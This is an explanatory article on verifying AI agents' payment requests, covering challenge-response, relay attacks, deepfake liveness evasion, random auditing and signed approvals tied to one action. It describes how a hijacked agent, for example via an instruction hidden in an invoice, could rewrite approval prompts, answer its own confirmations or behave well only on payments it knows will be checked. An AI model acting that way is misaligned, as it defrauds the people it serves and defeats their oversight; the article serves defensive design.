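# Challenge-response and channel switching for verifying who is behind an AI agent's actions

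## What verifying an actor involves

Challenge-response verification checks who or what is behind a request before a computer system carries it out. The verifier sends something unpredictable, such as a random code, and judges the answer. Websites and banks built these checks for people. AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and take actions on someone's behalf, now log in to accounts and start payments too. A single request can therefore involve a company's password, a piece of software and a person who may not have agreed to it.

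Suppose a company gives an AI agent access to its accounting software and bank account. The agent submits a request to send $250,000 to a new payee. According to an attached note, the finance director approved it. The login is valid, but nobody on the payments team has spoken to the director, and the team has to decide whether to release the money.

Agents with this kind of reach are already on sale. OpenAI's Dots, assistants inside ChatGPT, can send emails and make purchases through any accounts a user gives them access to. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* (Forlini, 2026) reports that they are available on a $20-a-month plan. *AI Agents Start Paying Invoices Inside Supplier Portals* (PYMNTS, 2026) describes how the billing company Billtrust verifies an agent from the payments company BILL before admitting it to a supplier's portal. *AI Agents Are Getting Their Own Bank Accounts* (PYMNTS,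 2026) reports that Ant International has launched a business account from which agents can move money under set permissions.

Large American banks have mostly refused to let outside AI agents move customers' money. PYMNTS's *Big Banks Won't Let Outside AI Agents Move Money* (2026) reports that JPMorgan Chase, Citigroup, Bank of America and Charles Schwab all announced this position within one week in October 2026, though authorized connectors may read balances. *You don't want rogue agents* (Hong, 2026) describes a partial restriction at the German bank Scalable Capital, where AI assistants can place trades that the customer approves but cannot make payments or withdraw money.

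### Five questions about one payment

The payments team could be asking any of these:

1. Which key or account sent the request?
2. Which person is behind it?
3. Is that person live and present now, or is the face or voice synthetic?
4. Which program or model is acting?
5. Did the person approve exactly this action, meaning $250,000 to this payee?

A yes to one of these questions does not answer the others. The valid login shows only that the sender had the company's credential, which many senders may have. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) cites figures of 45.6% for organizations that run their agents on shared API keys (long passwords that programs use) and only 21.9% for those that treat agents as identities of their own. If a company has one shared key, the request could come from the accounting agent, another script, or a thief with a copy of the key.

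Banks have met the same problem with customers who give their passwords to an AI assistant. One bank executive told Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, about struggling to tell agents apart and to distinguish an agent the customer had authorized from one that had gone rogue. Mills relies largely on unnamed sources, and a Morgan Stanley spokesperson said the bank had not observed rogue agents on its platforms, so it is hard to know how often agents exceed their instructions. However often that happens, a password works the same way for whoever enters it.

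Some hardware produces attestation, which is signed evidence about what software is running or where a key is kept. This can help the team establish which program is acting, but "which program" has several meanings. Otsuka and colleagues distinguish the trained model, the agent (a model plus its instructions and tools), the running process, and the authority that a person has delegated to any of these. A credential for the running process shows that a trusted process is acting, but doesn't guarantee what it will do next. For example, an attacker could hide an instruction in an invoice, and the company's own unaltered agent could follow it and send the $250,000.

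Suppose the finance director appears on a video call and says yes. Face-matching software compares her features with a stored record, but a good fake has the same features, so a match does not establish liveness. Even if she is there, she may have approved something else, such as $25,000 to the same payee or a batch of forty payments that she did not read. *Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), a white paper for the OpenID Foundation, which maintains login standards, warns that as agents spread, people will face thousands of authorization requests and start approving them by reflex.

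Conversely, an unfamiliar program may be doing exactly what the director wants, so a bank that blocks every outside agent turns away some customers whose instructions were genuine.

*Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents* (South, Marro and colleagues, 2025) proposes credentials that would let an outside service verify three facts together: that it is dealing with an AI agent, that the agent acts for a specific person, and that the agent has permission for specific actions. The paper separates authentication (who this is) from authorization (what it may do). These credentials would help the payments team a good deal, but the protection depends on how narrowly the director wrote the permission. If she let the agent pay any supplier up to $300,000, the permission also covers the fraudulent payee.

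### Challenges, nonces and second channels

A challenge gives the team evidence that the request itself does not contain. The payment system generates a random value, which cryptographers call a nonce (a number used once), and sends it to whoever is supposed to answer. The answer has to depend on that value. It can be a code typed back, a digital signature over the value, or a phrase spoken aloud. The system checks that the answer matches the value and arrived in time, and it never accepts the same value again.

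The nonce prevents replay, in which an attacker answers with a recording or an old response. For example, last month's audio of the director saying "approved" does not contain today's code. *Authenticator and Verifier Requirements*, part of the identity guidelines of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), requires a code sent to a person's device to have at least six digits, work only once, and expire within ten minutes. The verifier must disable the method after at most 100 wrong attempts in a row, so someone guessing among a million codes has about one chance in 10,000 of succeeding. When a machine signs the challenge, nobody has to type it, so the nonce can be longer. NIST asks for at least 64 bits, or about 18 billion billion possible values.

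Relay attacks are harder to stop. The attacker passes a fresh challenge to someone who can answer it, then passes the answer back. For example, the attacker builds a copy of the payment site, the director types her six-digit code into it, and the attacker enters the code on the real site a few seconds later. The real site accepts the code because it is new and correct. For this reason, NIST does not count any code that people type by hand as resistant to phishing. Relay also limits what a verifier can conclude from a correct answer about the person or program that sent it.

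An out-of-band channel is a message route separate from the one on which the request arrived. If the agent's request came through the accounting software, a message to an app on the director's phone is out-of-band. NIST allows both routes to end on the same device, provided the device does not leak information from one to the other without the person's involvement. An agent that can read the director's messages breaks that condition, and people give assistants such access for convenience. NIST does not allow email as an out-of-band channel.

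It has also stopped accepting prompts that show a code on each screen and ask the person to compare the two and tap "approve". Attackers had learned to send such prompts repeatedly until a tired user approved one. The person now has to transfer the code from one channel to the other.

In channel switching, the verifier moves the check to a different channel that it chooses itself. In a callback, for example, an employee on the payments team looks up the director's number in a record that predates the request and calls it. The employee ignores any contact details in the request because an attacker could answer a number supplied there. The employee then asks the director to name the payee and the amount, because a director who hears them read out may say yes automatically. To pass this check, an attacker who controls the agent's messages would also need to control the director's phone line.

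So the protection in a callback comes mostly from the number, and much less from the sound of the director's voice. A callback gives very little protection if someone recently changed the number. NIST places the telephone network in a restricted class, advises verifiers to check for recent SIM changes and number transfers before relying on it, and treats a change to the number on file as seriously as the enrollment of a new device.

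### What a correct answer can rest on

A challenge works only if the right party can answer it and an impostor cannot. That difference can come from a secret or key, from knowledge that two people share, or from a bodily or mental ability.

A passkey, the clearest case of a key, is a private key on a user's device that signs a challenge and works only for the site it was made for. *Web Authentication* (2026), a standard from the World Wide Web Consortium, sets out the steps. When the director registers, her device creates a pair of keys and sends the public one to the payment site, which stores it. At each login, the site's server produces a new random challenge, 32 bytes long in the sample code. Her browser passes the challenge to the device, which signs it after she provides a fingerprint or some other gesture. The server then checks the signature against the stored public key. A copy of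 the site at a slightly different web address cannot use the key, so the relay that worked against the six-digit code fails.

This method checks the key very well. W3C also describes the signed reply as proof of the user's presence and consent, but in an ordinary login the user consents only to signing in. The 32 random bytes contain no payee or amount, so an agent working inside the session after the director signs in could still submit the $250,000 payment under her name. To cover the payment, the system has to tie her approval to one amount and one payee, which European payment rules call dynamic linking. She also needs a trusted display, a screen whose text comes from software that the agent cannot influence.

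Checking shared knowledge requires no device. The employee on the callback might ask the director where they had lunch after the March audit. The check works only if nobody else knows the answer and no record of it exists, and an agent with access to the director's mail and calendar may well find the restaurant. Each question can also be used only about once, since anyone listening learns the answer. Websites made this weakness worse by asking every user for facts that many people know, such as the name of a first pet, and NIST now forbids sites to prompt for such answers when users choose passwords. A code word that the two colleagues agreed on in advance is a secret rather than shared knowledge, and they can replace it.

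Ability-based challenges require something the impostor's tools cannot yet do. On a video call, for example, the verifier tells the person to turn her head, pass a hand across her face or read four random digits aloud. Puzzles that separate people from scripts work on the same principle. So do some attempts to recognize a model by its fingerprint, a pattern in its answers that distinguishes it from other models.

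As AI improves, a check based on a secret key holds up better than one based on an ability, such as turning one's head on camera. NIST requires keys with at least 112 bits of security strength, so forging a signature takes on the order of 2 to the power of 112 steps, and a better video generator doesn't reduce that number. Someone can still steal the key or use a persuasive fake to trick its owner into using it. A head turn protects the payment only until face-swapping software can follow the movement convincingly, and the verifier may not notice when that happens.

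### Fakes and error rates

Liveness detection checks that a face or voice comes from a living person who is there now. Attackers can get around it in two ways. In a presentation attack, they show a fake to a real camera, such as a video of the director playing on a tablet. In an injection attack, they feed synthetic video or audio into the system in place of the camera or microphone signal. Real-time face swaps, which put the director's face on the attacker's live video, are usually injected. Software that looks for screen glare or the edge of a mask can't detect an injection attack, because no screen or mask is involved.

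NIST requires presentation attack detection for face recognition and says tests should show that fewer than 7% of impostors' fakes get through. To counter injection attacks, it advises verifiers to check the integrity of the camera and the device using it. It does not allow voice comparison, and it accepts a face or fingerprint only together with a physical device. A successful face scan does not show that the person meant to approve anything, since a phone's camera can capture a face while its owner is doing something else. NIST therefore also asks for a deliberate act, such as pressing a button.

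Liveness checks produce a score, and the operator has to choose a cutoff. The false acceptance rate (APCER in liveness standards) is the share of attacks the check lets through, and the false rejection rate (BPCER) is the share of genuine users it turns away. A stricter cutoff lowers the false acceptance rate but raises the false rejection rate. False rejections matter more when attacks are rare. If one payment request in 10,000 is fraudulent, a check with a 5% false rejection rate stops about 500 honest requests for every fraudulent one submitted.

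Researchers often report AUC instead, a single number that does not depend on the cutoff. It is the chance that a detector gives a random attack a more suspicious score than a random genuine case, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. A detector with a high AUC may still be unreliable at a cutoff a bank could accept. For example, if the scores for attacks and for genuine users follow bell curves of equal width, a detector with an AUC of 0.92 that turns away only 1% of genuine users misses about 63% of attacks.

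## Theory: what a correct answer proves

### Replay and relay

A correct answer to a random challenge shows that, barring luck, someone produced it after the verifier sent the challenge, which rules out replay. The answer does not show who produced it, and relay attacks exploit this.

An old chess puzzle has the same structure. A beginner plays two grandmasters at once in separate rooms, as white against one and black against the other, and copies each grandmaster's moves onto the other board. The grandmasters are really playing each other, so the beginner either beats one of them or draws with both. Every move the beginner makes is new and of grandmaster quality, but neither grandmaster learns anything about how well the beginner plays.

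Desmedt, Goutier and Bengio, in *Special Uses and Abuses of the Fiat-Shamir Passport Protocol*, turned this trick into an attack on a real identification method in 1987. The cryptographers Amos Fiat and Adi Shamir had designed the method for passports and credit cards. The cardholder, Alice, has a secret number s. The square of s, calculated modulo a large number n, is a public value v tied to her name, and nobody can feasibly get from v back to s without factoring n. Each round has three steps:

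1. Alice's card picks a random number r and sends r².
2. The checker sends back one random bit.
3. The card replies with r if the bit is 0, or with r times s if the bit is 1. The checker squares the reply and compares it with r² or with r² times v.

An impostor can prepare for a 0 or for a 1 but not for both, because anyone who had both replies could divide one by the other to get s. The impostor passes one round half the time, and 20 rounds about once in a million attempts. The checker learns nothing that would help it pose as Alice later. Shamir told a newspaper that the owners of a Mafia-owned store could not impersonate him even after he had shopped there a million times.

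Desmedt and his co-authors answered with an example they called the mafia fraud. Alice is paying in a restaurant that belongs to a gang, while a gang member across town is choosing a diamond. The jeweler's terminal sends a challenge to the gang member's card, which forwards it by radio to the restaurant. The restaurant's terminal sends the same challenge to Alice's card, and her card's answer travels back the same way. The jeweler concludes that Alice is standing in the shop. The gang succeeds without breaking the mathematics, even though Alice and the jeweler both follow the protocol correctly.

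The gang has to do all this while Alice is paying. *Secure Implementation of Identification Systems* (Bengio, Brassard and colleagues, 1991) points out that the answers the gang collected are useless once she has finished. The paper also rejects a popular remedy, in which the checker identifies itself to Alice as well, because the gang can forward those messages too. Its own solution is to seal the card inside a metal box that blocks radio signals until the card has finished answering, but a payments team has no equivalent way to isolate a finance director in another city.

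Passkeys block relay through a copied site, but they do not help if the key's owner cooperates with the impostor. In a 1991 paper, Bengio and colleagues describe a "terrorist fraud", in which Alice knowingly feeds answers to someone who is crossing a border under her name. She could also rent out her secret and gain an alibi, since the records would show her abroad. Some people might share a secret just to save time, like the businesspeople in the paper who copy themselves so that their clones can handle public relations. A director who gives her login to an AI agent does much the same thing. In all these cases the protocol correctly identifies the secret, but its owner may not be the one using it.

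### Timing the answer

Relaying a message takes time, so a verifier with a good clock may be able to detect a relay. *Distance-Bounding Protocols* (Brands and Chaum, 1994) presents the first complete protocol for this. The responder first chooses n secret random bits and commits to them by sending them in a sealed form that it cannot change later. The verifier then sends n random bits one at a time and times each reply. The responder immediately sends back 0 if the bit matches its own next secret bit and 1 if it does not. After n exchanges, the responder unseals its bits and signs the whole conversation.

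Nothing travels faster than light, which covers about 30 centimeters in a nanosecond. If an answer comes back within 100 nanoseconds, the signal traveled at most 30 meters there and back, so the responder is at most 15 meters away. The gang member at the jeweler's has to reply before a signal could reach the restaurant and return, so he or she can only guess. If the gang questioned Alice's card in advance with guessed challenges, her final signature would cover the wrong bits wherever a guess was wrong. According to *Comparing Distance Bounding Protocols* (2015), the attacker's chance of success over n exchanges is (1/2)^n, the lowest possible, or about one in a million for 20 exchanges. A distant cardholder who pretends to be nearby has the same chance. Brands and Chaum left terrorist fraud as an open problem.

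The method needs very fast hardware. The exchanges use single bits because even a short calculation takes time, and each microsecond of slack lets the responder be another 150 meters away. The standard for ordinary contactless cards, ISO 14443, is much looser. It lets a card request almost five seconds to reply, which is enough time to relay the messages over thousands of kilometers.

Over the internet, distance bounding reveals very little. If network delays vary by 10 milliseconds, the uncertainty about distance is up to 1,500 kilometers. People add far more delay than networks do. In *Not All Challenges Are Equal*, Firc, Drtil and colleagues (2026) asked volunteers on webcams to make gestures such as turning the head or covering the mouth, and genuine users took a median of 3.1 seconds to pass the software's check. A 3.1-second response shows only that the responder is within about 465,000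 kilometers, which is farther than the Moon. For an AI agent, distance is often the wrong thing to measure, since the company's own agent may run in a data center on another continent while the thief is in the next building.

Delay can still be a clue when an attacker's software has to process each answer. In the same experiment, responses took a median of 3.6 seconds with one face-swapping program and 4.0 seconds with another. Average delay alone separated fake sessions from genuine ones better than guessing would (AUC 0.732), but many honest users are slower than many attackers, and faster hardware would shrink the difference. Other checks use a time limit to tell people from software by their speed.

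### Asking more than once

A verifier can reduce false acceptances by issuing several challenges. Suppose an attacker passes one challenge with probability p and an honest user passes with probability h. If the verifier issues k challenges with independent results and rejects anyone who fails one, the attacker is accepted with probability p^k and the honest user with probability h^k.

| Challenges (k) | Honest users, h = 0.95 | Attackers, p = 0.3 | Attackers, p = 0.9 |
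|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 30% | 90% |
| 3 | 86% | 2.7% | 73% |
| 5 | 77% | 0.24% | 59% |
| 10 | 60% | 0.0006% | 35% |

Three challenges stop nearly all the weaker attackers but also turn away 14% of honest users. Repeated challenges work poorly against the stronger attackers. The gap between honest users' pass rate and these attackers' pass rate is largest at 13 challenges, when it is 26 percentage points and only 51% of honest users pass.

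The verifier can reject fewer honest users by allowing some mistakes. If it sets five challenges and requires at least four correct answers, 98% of honest users and 3.1% of the weaker attackers pass. This is better than requiring three out of three, but 92% of the stronger attackers also pass. To separate them from honest users, the verifier needs a very long test. With 100 challenges and at most seven mistakes allowed, 87% of honest users and 21% of the stronger attackers pass.

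Baignères, Sepehrdad and Vaudenay (2010) use Chernoff information to calculate how many repetitions such protocols need. It measures how quickly the chance of mistaking one group for the other shrinks as answers accumulate. In the example above, that chance halves roughly every two challenges when p is 0.3, and roughly every 150 when p is 0.9.

An attacker who sees all the challenges at once might do better by working on them together. *Chernoff-type Direct Product Theorems*, by Impagliazzo, Jaiswal and Kabanets, proves a limit on this advantage for puzzles that the verifier can mark because it made them, including CAPTCHAs, the distorted-text tests that websites use to keep out scripts. If every attacker with limited computing time fails a single random puzzle with probability at least δ, then the chance of making noticeably fewer than δk mistakes on k independent puzzles falls exponentially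 as k grows, even if the attacker works on them together. In some other settings, such as protocols with many rounds of messages, asking several times in parallel may not reduce the attacker's chance of success at all.

The theorem gives no practical guarantee for a short test. If attackers fail 10% of puzzles, honest users fail 5%, and the verifier allows a 7.5% failure rate, the proven upper bound on an attacker's chance of passing stays above 100% until there are about 71,000 puzzles. Real attackers would probably do much worse than this bound, but that doesn't follow from the proof.

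Independence is the weakest assumption in the p^k formula. Suppose 30% of attackers have software that always copes with a hand in front of the face, and the other 70% have software that never does. A trial with a single hand challenge lets through 30% of attacks, so the tester records p = 0.3 and expects three such challenges to let through 2.7%, but they let through the same 30%. The theorem doesn't apply here, because it requires every attacker to fail some of the time.

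Face-swapping tools tend to succeed or fail in this consistent way. FaceFusion, a publicly available program, has an optional module that detects objects in front of the face and leaves them out of the swapped area, so the attacker's real hand stays visible whether it covers an eye or the mouth. When Firc and colleagues tested FaceFusion with this module on, their detector separated fake video from genuine video less well while people covered part of their face (AUC 0.840) than while they sat still (0.910). They had only six volunteers and did not repeat the test with the module off, so the module may not have caused the drop. But a verifier who responded to a doubtful result by asking for another hand over the face would have learned little.

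Mixing different kinds of challenge should help more than repeating one kind, because an attacker whose software renders hands well may still fail on a sharp head turn. But the results for different gestures can be correlated, since the same graphics card, lighting and photographs of the victim affect all of them.

### The most that k challenges can show

The calculations so far take p as given. The limit on how well any test can do, whatever detector it uses, depends only on how much real and synthetic responses differ.

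Suppose the verifier records everything about a response, including the picture, the sound and the delay. Real responses follow one probability distribution and synthetic responses follow another. The total variation distance between them, written d, is the largest difference between the probabilities they assign to the same set of recordings. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they never overlap. Any rule for accepting responses amounts to choosing a set of recordings to accept, so the probability of accepting a real response can exceed the probability of accepting a synthetic one by at most d.

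*Total Variation Distance between Product Distributions* (Avital, Kontorovich and colleagues, 2026) states that if a response is equally likely to be real or fake, the best possible test is right with probability (1 + d)/2, where d is the total variation distance between the distributions of real and fake responses. With d = 0.01, that is 50.5%.

To extend the limit to k challenges, picture drawing real and synthetic responses in pairs. It is always possible to arrange the pairs so that each side keeps its own distribution and the two members of a pair are identical with probability 1 − d. With k independent challenges, all k pairs are identical with probability (1 − d)^k. When that happens, the verifier has the same evidence in both cases and must treat them alike. Its decisions can differ only in the remaining cases, so:

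acceptance rate for real users − acceptance rate for fakes ≤ 1 − (1 − d)^k

*On the tensorization of the variational distance* (Kontorovich, 2024) uses the same step for two distributions, where distances a and b combine to at most a + b − ab, or 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b). Repeating this step gives the formula above.

With d = 0.01 and k = 5, the limit is 4.9 percentage points. A verifier that accepts 95% of real users must also accept at least 90% of fakes. The limit reaches 50 points only after 69 challenges.

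The verifier often cannot reach the limit. It can if 1% of fake responses contain an unmistakable glitch that never appears in real ones, because it can wait for the glitch. But the only clue may be a slight tendency, such as a blink that comes early in 50.5% of fake responses and 49.5% of real ones. Kontorovich proves that in such balanced cases the difference grows no faster than the square root of k. After 100 challenges, the general limit is 63 points, but the early blink can produce a difference of at most 10.

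The limit also assumes that comparing the responses gives the verifier no extra information. A generator might produce five clips that each look real but show a mole in slightly different places. A verifier who compared the clips could do better than the formula allows. If the responses are also consistent with each other, the limit holds even when the verifier chooses later questions based on earlier answers.

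*A Dual-Stream Challenge-Response Protocol for Ocular Liveness Verification* (Kably, 2026) proposes a test in which a person watches a dot that moves and changes brightness at random, while a camera records where the eye looks and how the pupil reacts. A real-time fake reacts slightly later because software has to draw it. Kably simulated 10,000 trials each for real and fake responses, with timing as the only possible difference. When the fake lagged by 25 milliseconds, ten rounds raised the AUC from 0.717 to 0.966. When it had no lag, the AUC stayed at about 0.5, the level of chance, however many rounds there were.

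These figures come from a model of the eye, not from tests on people. They also treat the lag in each round as independent, although a fast computer will tend to be fast every time, and Kably warns that extra rounds may help less than the figures suggest. The test also can't detect a relay in which another living person watches the dot, because that person's pupils respond naturally.

### Whether defenders can stay ahead

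Verifiers can choose new challenges, so d need not keep shrinking. When generators learn to handle one challenge, such as a head turn, the verifier could ask for something they still do badly. *DF-Captcha* (Mirsky, 2022), a draft paper based on a patent filing, argues that this gives defenders a lasting advantage.

In the proposed system, the caller on a suspicious call must perform a task such as folding an ear, spilling some water or humming a tune. Software finds the moment the caller performs the task and compares it with recordings of other people doing the same. Mirsky argues that attackers should struggle for two reasons. They would need training data that covers many unrelated activities, preferably featuring the victim, and a model built to produce a convincing face would also have to get water, cloth and hands right. Mirsky also claims that adding a task to the list is much easier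 than building a better generator.

Picking tasks at random from a long list gives the verifier some advantage, because the attacker has to prepare for the whole list and the verifier needs to see only one failure. Suppose the verifier picks three tasks at random from a list of 40, and the attacker's software can do 36 of them. The attacker passes all three about 72% of the time. If the verifier adds ten tasks that the software can't do, the figure falls to about 36%.

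The argument assumes that each new task requires separate work from the attacker, but one improvement may cover many tasks. FaceFusion's module handles objects in front of the face in general, so ten new tasks involving a hand or a cup might require little extra work. In a face swap, the attacker also really folds an ear or spills the water, so the software only has to change the face. Mirsky's evidence was screenshots of one program that animated a single photograph and produced visible defects on a sample of the tasks. The draft reports no error rates.

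Adding tasks also has drawbacks for the defender. Honest callers, including people with limited movement or a poor camera, must be able to perform each task on request. Someone also has to test each task against current attack software, as Firc and colleagues recommend, since a task that exposed older tools may not expose new ones. Attackers can practice against a known list in private, and the verifier may not find out that a task has stopped working.

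A year later, Frankovits and Mirsky (2023) took a much bleaker view of generated media in *Discussion Paper*, calling the search for flaws in fake audio and video "a losing battle". They expect "perfect" deepfakes to arrive and detectors that rely only on flaws to become ineffective within years. They advise defenders to plan for media that contains no forensic trace of its origin.

Frankovits and Mirsky aim this criticism at passive detection, in which software watches a call without asking the caller to do anything. They still recommend active challenges like those in DF-Captcha. This is hard to reconcile with their prediction, because the DF-Captcha detector also looks for visible or audible flaws, though at a moment the verifier chooses. If real-time fakes become near-perfect for whatever the caller is asked to do, d approaches zero for active challenges too. New tasks can delay that,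 and the delay may be valuable, but nobody has shown that the supply of suitable tasks is unlimited.

Their other recommendation, out-of-band defenses, holds up better. These defenses use information from outside the call, such as where it came from or whether the real director is on a call at that moment, and a better picture of her face does not change that information.

### Why a secret key escapes the limit

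The total variation limit also applies to keys, but here d is close to 1. The director's device always produces a valid signature for today's nonce, and someone without the key has a negligible chance of producing one with any realistic amount of computing. Their pass rates therefore differ by almost 100 percentage points, so one challenge is enough.

Better generators do not close this gap because examples of a secret in use don't help them. Every public video of the director is training data for a model of her face, and a perfect fake of her face defeats the check. In the Fiat-Shamir protocol, anyone can forge a perfect recording of Alice's card at work by choosing the checker's bit first and then calculating numbers that fit it. Genuine recordings therefore give an attacker nothing they couldn't have made themselves. The forgeries do no harm because the attacker still cannot reliably answer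 a bit that arrives after they have sent r².

This security depends on limits to computing power. With unlimited computation, or a mathematical breakthrough, an attacker could factor n and recover Alice's secret.

The limit applies in full again if the verifier wants to know who is using the key. An agent that holds the director's key produces the same signatures she would, so d between the two is zero and the verifier cannot tell them apart, however many challenges it sends.

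Bengio and colleagues argue that if a checker could compare bodies with perfect accuracy, adding a face check would make Alice's secret unnecessary. She could give her name, and the checker would look her up in a trusted public file. If an impostor can mimic her body, they consider the added protection illusory, and dangerous to anyone who relies on it.

### Checking a random share of actions

A valid key does not show what its owner wants, so the payments team may still need to call the director. The team could call her about a random sample of payments instead of every one.

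Suppose the team checks 5% of actions, chosen independently, and a check always exposes a fraudulent one. A fraudulent action escapes with probability 0.95, and 20 of them all escape with probability 0.95^20, or 36%. The team therefore has a 64% chance of catching a repeat offender within 20 fraudulent actions and a 95% chance within 59. If the call exposes only half of the frauds it covers, the chance of catching the offender within 20 falls to 40%.

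The same policy stops a single irreversible act only 5% of the time, which gives a thief a reason to take everything at once. A thief who tries to steal $250,000 in 20 equal payments, and has to stop when caught, gets away with about $152,000 on average, compared with $237,500 for a single payment.

The team can do better by choosing checks according to what is at stake. Suppose it handles 1,000 payments a day, 20 of them large and irreversible, and can make 50 calls. It could check all 20 and spread the other 30 calls at random over the remaining 980. The chance of catching a repeat offender within 20 small payments would fall from 64% to about 46%, but no large payment would go out without a call. The team could also hold some payments for a day, so that a check made after the request can still stop them.

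The random choice must stay secret until the agent has committed to the action. If the agent can tell which payments the team will check, it can behave well on those and misbehave on the rest, and the team will catch nothing.

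## Proofs and simulations: separate channels and approvals tied to one action

Calling the director protects a payment only if the agent that requested it cannot interfere with the call. The same is true of a phone prompt, a text message or any other second channel.

### When a second channel is independent

Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026), in *Approve What, Exactly?*, assume that an attacker fully controls the agent. The attacker can then use everything the agent can reach, including its memory, its tools, the chats it can read or write, the computer it runs on and any passwords stored there. A second channel is independent only if the agent cannot read it, answer on it or write what it shows.

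A channel can fail any of these tests without anyone noticing. If the director's text messages also appear on the laptop where the agent works, the agent can read a code sent to her phone. If she confirms payments in a company chat where the agent posts on her behalf, the agent can answer for her. If the prompt on her phone uses wording from the agent's request, the agent controls what she thinks she is approving. This last problem is easy to miss because the phone may be secure.

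A factor's independence depends on where it is kept, not its type. A passkey stored on the agent's own computer gives no protection against that agent, and neither does a code generator whose secret the agent can read.

Kodathala and colleagues cite two failures from *Agents of Chaos*, a two-week exercise in which researchers attacked working agents. In one, two agents were rightly suspicious of an email, but then checked the owner's identity by asking the possibly compromised account to confirm it. In the other, an agent asked twice for confirmation before a destructive reset, but both confirmations came from the requester, who was not the owner.

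An independent channel is still not enough. The director's approval also has to cover the exact action that the system then carries out.

### Four ways to ask the director

Suppose the director told the agent to pay a regular supplier $2,500. An attacker who has taken control of the agent makes it request $250,000 for a new payee instead. The payment system holds the request until it receives an approval.

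If the check is a "yes" in the agent's own chat, the $250,000 goes out, because the agent displays the question and can also supply the answer. Even if the director types "yes" herself, she is replying to whatever the agent shows her.

If the agent writes the text of the approval prompt, it can mislead the approver even though it cannot tap the button on her phone. It can describe a $250,000 payment as "Pay our regular supplier $2,500". She taps "approve", and the $250,000 goes out with a genuine approval from the right person on the right device.

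The director receives a six-digit one-time code and enters it where the agent can see it, believing it is for the $2,500 payment. The code contains no payee or amount, so the agent can use it to release the $250,000.

**A signed approval of the exact action.** The payment system itself writes the text shown on the director's phone, including the $250,000 amount and the new payee's name. Her device signs those details only if she approves, so if she refuses, the agent has nothing to submit. An approval she signed for the $2,500 payment would not work either, because the payment system would find that the details differ.

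The signed approval is the only one of the four that gives an attentive director a fair chance to stop the payment. She still has to read the screen and recognize that something is wrong. Measuring how often people miss an altered payee or amount requires experiments with human participants.

### Dynamic linking in European payment law

European law already requires something close to a signed approval for many electronic payments. Strong customer authentication requires payers to prove their identity with two independent factors. For remote payments, technical standards from 2018 also require dynamic linking. According to Kodathala and colleagues, this means the authentication code must be linked to the amount and the payee, the payer must see both while authenticating, and changing either must invalidate the code.

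A bank can tie an approval to one payment by calculating the code from the amount, the payee and a secret key. A code for $2,500 to the regular supplier then fails when the agent submits it with $250,000 and a different account number. If the agent requests the larger payment from the start, the bank has to show the director the real amount and payee before she authenticates.

The rule covers only payments, so a company that lets agents delete files or change access permissions has to design its own equivalent. It also covers only two details of a payment, so changing the invoice reference or delivery address would not void the code.

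The law firm Ashurst advises that strong customer authentication still applies in the EU and the UK when an AI agent initiates a payment on a payer's behalf. According to Ashfords' *When an AI agent makes the wrong payment, who carries the loss?*, the British government consulted in July 2026 on whether the rules on authentication, consent and liability need to change for payments by agents.

The EU is also replacing its payment rules with a new regulation and directive. Parliament and the Council, which represents the member states, reached a deal in November 2025. National ambassadors approved it on April 22, 2026, and the new regulation covers strong authentication, according to Agence Europe's *EU countries approve European Parliament/EU Council agreement on payment services reform* (2026). The Council formally adopted its position on October 29 by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites,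 two clocks*, 2026). As of November 2, Parliament still had to hold its second reading, so neither text was law.

The regulation will enter into force 20 days after publication and generally apply 21 months after that, according to the software vendor Finologee, which worked from the agreed draft. Sartor and Orban (2026), in *Payment Services Regulation (PSR) in 2026*, projected a compliance deadline in the first half of 2028, but they wrote before the October vote. If the EU published the regulation on January 1, 2027, it would generally apply from late October 2028. Banks have to follow the 2018 standards until the new rules apply.

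### Backchannel approval

Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication (CIBA) is a standard way to move an approval onto a separate device. *OpenID Connect Client-Initiated Backchannel Authentication Flow* (Fernandez, Walter and colleagues, 2021) gives the examples of a bank teller who needs to authenticate a customer and a shopper who uses a phone to approve a payment at a terminal. The OpenID Foundation also publishes a version of CIBA for financial services.

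With the company's accounting agent, an approval would go as follows:

1. The agent's application sends a request directly to the identity provider, the service that manages the director's login. The request includes something that identifies her, such as her email address.
2. The provider immediately returns a reference number and contacts her phone.
3. She authenticates on the phone and approves or refuses.
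4. The application learns the result. It can check repeatedly, wait for a notification and then collect the result, or have the provider send the result directly.
5. If she approved, the application receives an access token, a digital pass that it presents when it carries out the action.

This suits agents because they may need permission hours after the director gave instructions. As South points out, the agent can continue with other work while it waits.

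CIBA keeps the agent from answering as long as the agent cannot access the phone, but it does not ensure that the director sees the real payment. The standard lets the application supply an optional "binding message" for her phone. Fernandez and colleagues intended this as a short visual cue, such as a random code shown on both devices for the user to match. South suggests that agents use it to give people rich context about the requested action, so a compromised agent might write the description itself.

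*Secure “Human in the Loop” Interactions for AI Agents*, a guide from Auth0, which sells login software, includes sample code in which the application writes this message. The guide states that even a compromised agent can't take sensitive actions without explicit human approval. That may be true, but if the agent can change the message, the director may approve the $250,000 when the message shows $2,500.

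The message may also be too short. Documentation from another vendor, Transmit Security, limits it to 20 characters, with no spaces, commas or currency signs. "250000-to-Acme-Ltd" fits, but leaves no room for a full account number.

Some systems combine CIBA with another standard that sends structured details, such as separate fields for the payee and the amount. Kodathala and colleagues note that these details still come from the system making the request. The process also produces a token rather than the director's own signature over what she approved.

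### A gateway for approvals

Kodathala and colleagues built Agent Step-Up, a system that combines an independent channel with a signature over the exact action. Its main part is a gateway, a program on a separate computer that the agent cannot control. The gateway holds the credentials for the bank account, so the agent can pay someone only by sending a request to the gateway.

The $250,000 request would pass through these steps:

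1. **Request.** The agent submits the payee, the amount and any other details. It may add an explanation in its own words.
2. **Fixed description.** The gateway rewrites the request in a standard format, so that it has one unambiguous form. It rejects unknown fields and requests with more than one amount. The agent's explanation is not part of the description.
3. **Digest.** The gateway calculates a 256-bit digest of the description. Changing a single digit of the amount produces a different digest, and nobody knows a practical way to find two descriptions that share one.
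4. **Policy.** The gateway's rules decide whether to allow the request, refuse it or ask a person. A new payee triggers a question. The agent receives only a reference number.
5. **Trusted display.** The director opens a page on her phone that comes straight from the gateway. It shows the payee, the amount and every other detail from the fixed description. The agent's explanation sits in a closed box with the label "untrusted".
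6. **Signature.** Her passkey signs a challenge calculated from the digest, the reference number and a nonce. The gateway checks the signature against her stored public key.
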